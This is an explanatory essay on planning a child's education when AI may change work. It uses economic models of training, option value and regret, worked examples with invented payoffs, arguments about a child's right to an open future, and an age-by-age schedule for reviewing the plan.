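Sigal Samuel, an advice columnist at Vox, puts wellbeing and public action ahead of private career planning. Vox's *What should you be teaching your kids right now* (2026) begins with a question from Bryan Walsh, an editor with an eight-year-old. Walsh worries about choosing the wrong school when nobody knows which skills will matter in fifteen years. He takes some comfort from research Samuel had cited suggesting that family background matters more than which school a child attends.

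The case for public action is strongest if AI does most paid work by the 2040s, because government policy would then matter more than qualifications. It is weaker if careers stay much as they are now, because a parent who campaigns for better schools still has to help their own child choose subjects. The case for putting wellbeing first depends less on the forecast, since a happy childhood is worth having whatever happens to the job market. However, a family that gave up on mathematics to avoid arguments over homework might regret it by 2044.

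## Choosing an education when the future is uncertain

The assumptions in economic models of education are explicit, unlike those in most career advice, so a family can disagree with them. Several of these models are relevant to whether a child should specialise, study broadly or delay the choice, and simple arithmetic shows which assumptions would change the answer.

### Who pays for a skill

In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) asked who pays for training if workers can leave afterwards. He classified training by how many employers could use it. General training is useful in many firms, while specific training raises a worker's output more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Because these categories are about firms rather than occupations, a junior doctor's training is general. Other hospitals can use it, although it is worth little outside medicine.

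A firm that paid for general training would lose its money whenever a rival hired the worker away. Becker therefore expected trainees to pay for general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn, and expected firms and workers to share the cost of specific training:

starting wage = value of the trainee's work − (1 − a) × cost of training

Here a is the share of the later benefit that the firm keeps, and the value of the work is what the trainee could produce if they weren't training. Suppose the work is worth $40,000 a year and the training costs $10,000, including lost working time. The trainee earns $30,000 if the training is completely general (a = 0), and $35,000 if the firm will keep half the benefit (a = 0.5).

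The American armed forces paid for general training, and many of the people they trained left. Becker noted that well over 90% of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the military. Some private firms pay for general training too. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites later research showing that firms have a reason to pay for it when wages rise more slowly than skills. But a family can't count on an employer to pay for skills that would help a child leave that employer, so families and taxpayers bear most of the cost.

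Becker also considered how long a skill lasts. A course that raises pay by $5,000 a year until retirement at 65 is worth $225,000 to a 20-year-old but only $75,000 to a 50-year-old. If the skill it teaches is obsolete after ten years, the course is worth $50,000 to both. Faster change therefore weakens the case for doing nearly all of one's training in youth, at least for skills that date quickly.

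People still have to make some choices early, when they know least. Becker quoted the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that almost a generation passes between parents' choice of a trade for their child and its full results, and that the trade may have changed almost completely by then. People also can't sell a skill that is losing value the way an investor can sell shares in a declining company.

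In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall thought that much of a craftsman's skill was general, so a skilled worker could often change trades without losing much, as a good cricketer quickly picks up tennis. Experiments on the transfer of skills support him only when the two trades have a lot in common.

### Why fast change might favour general education

Krueger and Kumar, in *US-Europe Differences in Technology-Driven Growth*, apply similar reasoning to whole countries. In their earlier model, from 2003, vocational education makes people good at using existing technology, and general education makes them better able to use new technology. Firms adopt a new technology only if they can find people to run it, so a country that favours vocational education adopts new technologies more slowly. This does little harm while new technologies are rare, but the country falls further behind as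 they arrive faster.

Krueger and Kumar think this is what happened to Europe. Specialised training may have worked well in the 1960s and 1970s, but Europe has grown more slowly than America since the 1980s, when new technologies began to appear more quickly. They compared education policy with the usual explanations, such as rigid labour markets and heavy regulation, and education played a major role in their model.

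The mechanism is plausible, but Europe and the United States differ in so many ways that a model can't show which difference mattered. A country can also gain from having more people with a general education even if those people, like the Finnish students near the cut-off, don't earn more themselves.

Becker drew a similar conclusion for individuals. In an interview with CBS's MoneyWatch at age 78 (Lee, in *Gary Becker*), he recommended a liberal arts education to anyone who doesn't know what the economy will be like in twenty years, because people who understand basic principles can retrain more easily in mid-career. He pointed out that American college graduates earned about 80% more per hour than high-school graduates, up from about 40% in the 1970s. This evidence is weaker than his reasoning because it doesn't compare broad education with narrow education.

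### Schools that teach what AI makes easy to teach

Even a family that wants a broad education may not get one, because AI could change what schools choose to teach. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models a planner who divides students' time between two skills. AI makes one of them, such as routine coding, much easier to teach, but it also does that work in offices, which lowers its wage. The other skill, such as negotiation, gains less from AI teaching and keeps its value at work. A "naive" planner notices that students now learn more coding per hour and gives it more hours, while an "informed" planner also foresees the lower wage and gives it fewer.

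An example with invented numbers shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose a school splits ten hours a week between coding and another subject, students' skill in each grows with the square root of the hours spent, and both skills pay equally well. The best timetable is five hours each. If AI raises what students learn in each hour of coding by half, the naive planner increases coding to 6.9 hours. But if the wage for coding has halved by the time the students graduate, 3.6 hours would have been best. The students earn about 6% less than they would have with the best timetable. If the school had used AI but kept its original timetable, they would have earned only about 1% less.

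Unlike students caught in a cobweb cycle, Peterson's planner would be wrong even if nobody else changed their plans.

The model's main assumption is that the skills AI helps most to teach are also the ones it can most easily replace at work, and the evidence for this is thin. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would help to teach 90 skills, and used an AI language model to rank the same skills by how easily AI could replace them. The two rankings put roughly 69 of every 100 pairs of skills in the same order, but both are predictions, and neither uses wage data. The model also assumes that the fall in wages outweighs the gain from easier teaching. If the gain were larger, more coding lessons would be the right response.

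Peterson adds two complications. Schools may neglect persistence, which nobody grades, if AI removes the struggle that builds it. A middling level of some skills may also be worth no more than a basic level, because AI does the work in between. In that case, students should either stop at the basics or continue until they are experts. This advice is hard to follow because students have to pass through the middling level to become experts, and a 14-year-old can't be sure of getting past it.

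### What it is worth to decide later

*Option value* is the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. College has option value because students can leave. Suppose the first two years cost a student 10 more than they are worth, and the last two are equally likely to turn out to be worth +50 or −40. A student who had to commit to all four years would expect −10 + 5 = −5, and would not enroll. A student who could leave after two years would expect −10 + 25 = 15, because they would finish only if the last two years were worth +50. Enrolling is then a sensible choice, even though half of the students who make it will drop out and end up 10 worse off.

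*An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment* (Stange, 2012) estimated the value of being able to decide each year whether to continue college. Stange modeled these decisions using the records of American men who had been in high school around 1990. He then simulated what the men would have done if they had to commit to an amount of college before they started.

On average, high-school graduates would have paid $14,900 in 1992 dollars to keep the right to decide about college year by year. That was 14% of the total value of being able to go to college. Students of average ability gained the most, up to $25,000, because they were the least sure whether college suited them. The weakest students gained almost nothing, since few of them would have enrolled anyway. About 60% of the value came from what students learned in their first year.

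These figures depend on the model. Stange's alternative versions gave values between $14,900 and $44,600, although the option's share of the total stayed between 12% and 19%. Stange also left out the possibility of going back to college later, which is fairly common. According to *College timing endowment*, 16% of people with bachelor's degrees in one American survey had finished them after age 30.

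Stange's students learned mostly about themselves, such as whether they were good at college work and whether they liked it. A family worried about AI also wants to know which occupations will do well. *The Option Value of Human Capital* comes closer to that question, because its students can leave college when they learn what graduates like them will earn. Those who graduate can also take a job that needs no degree. Both options limit how badly choosing college can turn out.

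Stange's results also apply to choosing a track at school. He argues that early tracking does more harm to students who are unsure whether an academic or a vocational course suits them than to students who already know, such as a child who has long wanted to be a carpenter.

### Specialise now or wait until 16?

Waiting also has drawbacks, and another invented example shows when it is still worthwhile. Suppose there are two occupations, exactly one of which will thrive, and nobody can tell which when the child is small. Points measure everything a family wants from a career, including pay, security and enjoyment. Specialising early is worth 120 points in the right occupation and 50 in the wrong one. Waiting until 16 lowers either score by 10 points, because the child starts later and has less practice, but by then the family can pick the right occupation 75% of the time.

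| | Chance of picking the right occupation | If right | If wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise early | 50% | 120 | 50 | 85 |
| Wait until 16 | 75% | 110 | 40 | 92.5 |

Waiting wins by 7.5 points. More generally, if q is the chance of choosing correctly at 16:

gain from waiting = 70 × (q − 0.5) − 10

The 70 is the difference in points between the right and wrong occupation. Waiting is better only if q is above about 64%. If the family knows no more at 16 than it did at the start, waiting loses 10 points.

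Waiting longer can reduce the gain. If delaying the choice until age 20 meant losing another 10 points and raised q only to 80%, the gain would fall from 7.5 points to 1.

In this example, faster technological change makes information more valuable, because it makes the wrong occupation worse and perhaps the right one better. But it also makes information go out of date sooner. Suppose the payoffs spread out to 130 and 40. If q stays at 75%, the gain from waiting rises to 12.5 points, but if q falls to 60%, waiting loses 1 point. A fast-changing world therefore favours keeping options open only while the family will know substantially more later.

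The child born this month will be 16 in December 2042. If employers have largely settled how they use AI by then, the evidence about work in the 2050s could be very good. If AI is still changing work every year, that evidence may be no better than the 2008 projections were about 2026. Either way, the family will know much more about the child. A parent can't tell whether a baby will like mathematics or faint at the sight of blood, but it is usually obvious by 16. This knowledge is the more dependable reason to wait, because new technology doesn't make it obsolete.

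### Three plans for three futures

A family also has to decide how much to spend on education and how much to save. The next example, again with invented points, compares three plans under scenarios for 2044 based on experts' forecasts. Under early specialisation, the child trains for one occupation from a young age. Under a broad education, the child keeps studying a range of subjects until about 18. The third plan is also broad, but the family spends less on extras such as tutoring or an expensive university and invests the difference for the child.

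| | Gradual change | Large shifts between occupations | Most work automated | Average at odds of 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early specialisation | 120 | 50 | 20 | 89 |
| Broad education | 105 | 85 | 25 | 91 |
| Broad education plus savings | 95 | 80 | 55 | 86.5 |

The average for early specialisation, for instance, is 0.6 × 120 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 89. A broad education has the highest average, by a small margin. If gradual change had a 65% chance and large shifts a 25% chance, early specialisation would have the highest average, by half a point.

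Savings help most in the third future because wages would be a smaller part of people's income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that if AI could do all essential work, a growing part of income would go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. A child with shares in many companies would receive some of that income, but probably very little, because ownership is so concentrated. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42 and share ownership scores above 0.9.

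Growiec and colleagues think that giving everyone a stake in capital, or taxing capital to pay everyone an income, would reduce inequality the most. Either policy would also help a child whose parents had saved nothing, but the tax would reduce the return on other families' savings. The 55 points in the table are therefore a guess about both politics and economics.

### Regret and robust choices

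A family that doesn't trust the odds can compare the plans without them. One method uses *regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed for such decisions in 1951. A plan's regret is the difference between its result and the result of the best plan for the future that actually happens. If occupations shift, early specialisation gives 50 points and a broad education gives 85, so the regret of specialising early is 35.

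| Regret | Gradual change | Large shifts between occupations | Most work automated | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early specialisation | 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Broad education | 15 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Broad education plus savings | 25 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

Savage's rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is a broad education plus savings.

The two rules give different answers because only one uses the odds. Automation counts for only a tenth of the average, so doing well in that future raises a plan's average only a little. The regret rule depends only on each plan's largest regret, however unlikely it is. If the family averaged the regrets using the 60/30/10 odds, they would come to 14, 12 and 16.5, and a broad education would again be the best choice.

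The average is a good guide for someone who makes many similar decisions and can estimate the odds reasonably well, but a family makes this decision only once or twice, with rough odds. If gradual change stays twice as likely as large shifts, adding savings gives the higher average once the chance of automation exceeds about 22%. Serious forecasts fall on both sides of that figure. A family that saves gives up about 6 points on average if the true chance is 5%, and a family that doesn't save gives up 7 if it is 40%. These losses are similar, so uncertainty about the odds doesn't favour either plan very strongly.

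Another weakness of Savage's rule is that adding an option the family would reject can change its choice among the others. Suppose the family hears of an elite specialist school whose students would get 130 points under gradual change, 20 if occupations shift and 10 if machines do most work. A family following either rule would reject it. But the school raises the best possible result under gradual change from 120 to 130, so the worst regret of saving rises from 25 to 35, while that of a broad education stays at 30. Under Savage's rule, the family should now switch from saving to a broad education.

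A simpler approach is to look for a *robust choice*, one that does acceptably in every scenario, though it may be best in none. If the family decides that anything below 50 points would be a disaster, only the plan with savings qualifies, since the other two score 25 or less under automation. This seems a better reason to save than the one from the regret table. At the original odds, the family gives up 4.5 points on average for the extra security, much as it would pay a premium for insurance.

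For a family that can afford either broad plan, the rules disagree only about savings. With these payoffs, both reject early specialisation.

### Objections to breadth and to waiting

One objection is that a child who studies many subjects may not master any of them. Becker's theory supports this objection, because people who divide their time among several activities get less use from a skill that serves only one of them, and so have less reason to become very good at it. Skills that serve several activities well are also harder to find. The experiments on critical thinking support the objection too, because people reason best about subjects they know well.

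This objection could change the example's result. If breadth left a child with weaker skills worth 10 points less in every future, early specialisation would be the best plan by both rules. The averages for the two broad plans would fall to 81 and 76.5, compared with 89 for early specialisation. The worst regrets would be 25 for early specialisation, 30 for a broad education and 35 for the plan with savings. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether the child learns the broad subjects properly, which a timetable of short introductions to many topics would probably not achieve.

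Poorer families may not be able to wait or save. Marshall observed in *Principles of Economics* that parents are almost the only people likely to invest much in a young person's abilities, so a child's options depend on what the parents can afford. Becker explained that borrowing is a poor substitute for parents' money because a lender can't take back a skill if the borrower fails to pay. He doubted that this problem was unique to education, since an 18-year-old would also struggle to borrow money to start a business. But it is easier to put off starting a business for a few years than to put off an education.

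In the waiting example, a family that needs its child's wages might lose 20 points instead of 10 by waiting. It would then need a 79% chance of choosing correctly at 16 to come out ahead, so specialising early could be right for that family even if its neighbours should wait. Cheap ways to try out a course reduce this disadvantage. *Option Value and Transitions in a Model of Postsecondary Education* treats academic two-year colleges in the United States as a stepping stone, from which students can move on to a harder course or leave without having spent much. It estimates that abolishing these colleges would reduce total enrolment by 6%.

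The payoffs in these examples are made up, and better research wouldn't fix this for a child who starts work in the late 2040s. The arithmetic is useful mainly for finding out what a decision depends on. Here it depends on how much more the family will know when the child is 16, whether breadth weakens the child's skills, and whether the chance of near-total automation is closer to 5% or 40%. Parents who disagree about their child's education could at least find out which of these they disagree about.

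### The right to an open future

The examples treat the family as a single decision-maker, but parents make the choices and the child lives with the result. In a 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a child's future rights limit what parents may do. Adults have rights, such as the right to choose an occupation, that a small child can't use yet. Feinberg thought others must protect these rights until the child grows up, and that parents can violate them in advance by closing off too many options.

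Feinberg discussed court cases about Amish parents in the United States who wanted to take their children out of school at about 14. A child educated only for farm life can become a farmer but will find it almost impossible to become a doctor or an engineer. His objection is that parents who impose early specialisation make a decision that belongs to the child. This objection would hold even if early specialisation led to the better-paid life and had the highest score in every table.

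The philosopher Claudia Mills replied in 2003 that every upbringing closes off some options. A child can't spend the same hour on piano practice and football, and growing up in one language and one town makes some lives easier to imagine than others. Mills also doubted that a completely open future was worth wanting, because some of the best things in life require a long commitment. A child who tries twelve hobbies for a month each keeps many options open but doesn't get far in any of them.

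Mills is surely right that parents can't keep every option open, but some options are much harder to recover than others. An adult who never played football can join a local team at 25, while one who stopped learning mathematics at 13 would need years of study to become an engineer. Feinberg's principle is most useful if parents apply it to the few abilities that many later choices require, such as reading and mathematics. That leaves a child who loves the violin plenty of time to practise every day.

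It also matters whether the child or the parents want the commitment. A ten-year-old who begs for more violin lessons is using some of the freedom that Feinberg wanted to protect, though perhaps without an adult's understanding of the consequences. The child is using less of that freedom if the parents chose the violin because they think AI will never replace musicians.

### When to review the plan

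A family can choose a plan in 2026 and change it later. The schedule below applies the reasoning in the examples to a child born this month. The ages are approximate, and families in countries that select children at 10 will have to make some of the choices earlier.

| Age and years | Settle now | Leave open | What should change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5, to 2032 | Ordinary savings, if affordable; talking and reading with the child | Subjects, track and occupation | AI that employers use to do whole jobs, which would favour saving more |
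| 6–9, 2032–2036 | Fluent reading and arithmetic, including without AI | Subjects, track and occupation | The child falling behind, or a change in the rules for choosing tracks |
| 10–13, 2036–2040 | Mathematics and languages; one activity the child wants to do well | The track, where the school system allows it | A strong and lasting interest, or persistent unhappiness at school |
| 14–16, 2040–2043 | Subjects, and a track that still leads to higher education | The exact occupation | How young workers have fared since the 2020s, and what robots can do outside factories |
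| 17–19, 2043–2046 | A field or trade, preferably with work experience | The speciality within it | Recent leavers' jobs, pay ten years after qualifying, and how the first year goes |
| 20s, 2046–2056 | A first job that teaches | Whether to stay in the occupation | Fewer chances to practise, or AI taking over the tasks that experienced people do |

Reviews work better if the family decides in advance what would change its mind. In the savings example, a broad education would still have the highest average if new evidence raised the chance of near-total automation from 10% to 15%, but not if it raised the chance to 30%. An impressive demonstration of a new robot would probably justify only the smaller increase, while plumbing firms in several countries replacing their staff with robots would justify the larger one.

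At least until a child is about 16, evidence about the child should usually count for more than evidence about the economy. If a 12-year-old hates school and loves repairing bicycles, that will probably still be true in six years, and it is more likely to last than a forecast of the fastest-growing occupations of 2039.

Saving is one of the few things worth starting before it is clear how technology will change education and work. The money should preferably be available for the child to spend on anything, since the child may not go to university. But a family on a tight budget shouldn't go without books or a needed tutor to prepare for a future that may not happen.

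The advice to look for a first job that teaches comes from a new form of Becker's problem. Singh and colleagues model a firm that has to decide how much work to give its staff when AI can usually do it better. Leaving the work to AI raises output now, but the staff lose the skill to take over when it fails. There is some evidence of this among experienced doctors, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of bowel examinations before they began using AI. After they had become used to its help, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

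In the model, a firm has more reason to let workers practise if they choose employers partly for what they will learn. But it then tends to offer the practice to its more skilled staff, whom rivals most want to hire. If real firms behave this way, a young adult who arrives with solid knowledge will get better training, and one who relied on AI throughout school may get less. At an interview, a 22-year-old can ask what work beginners do themselves and who checks it.
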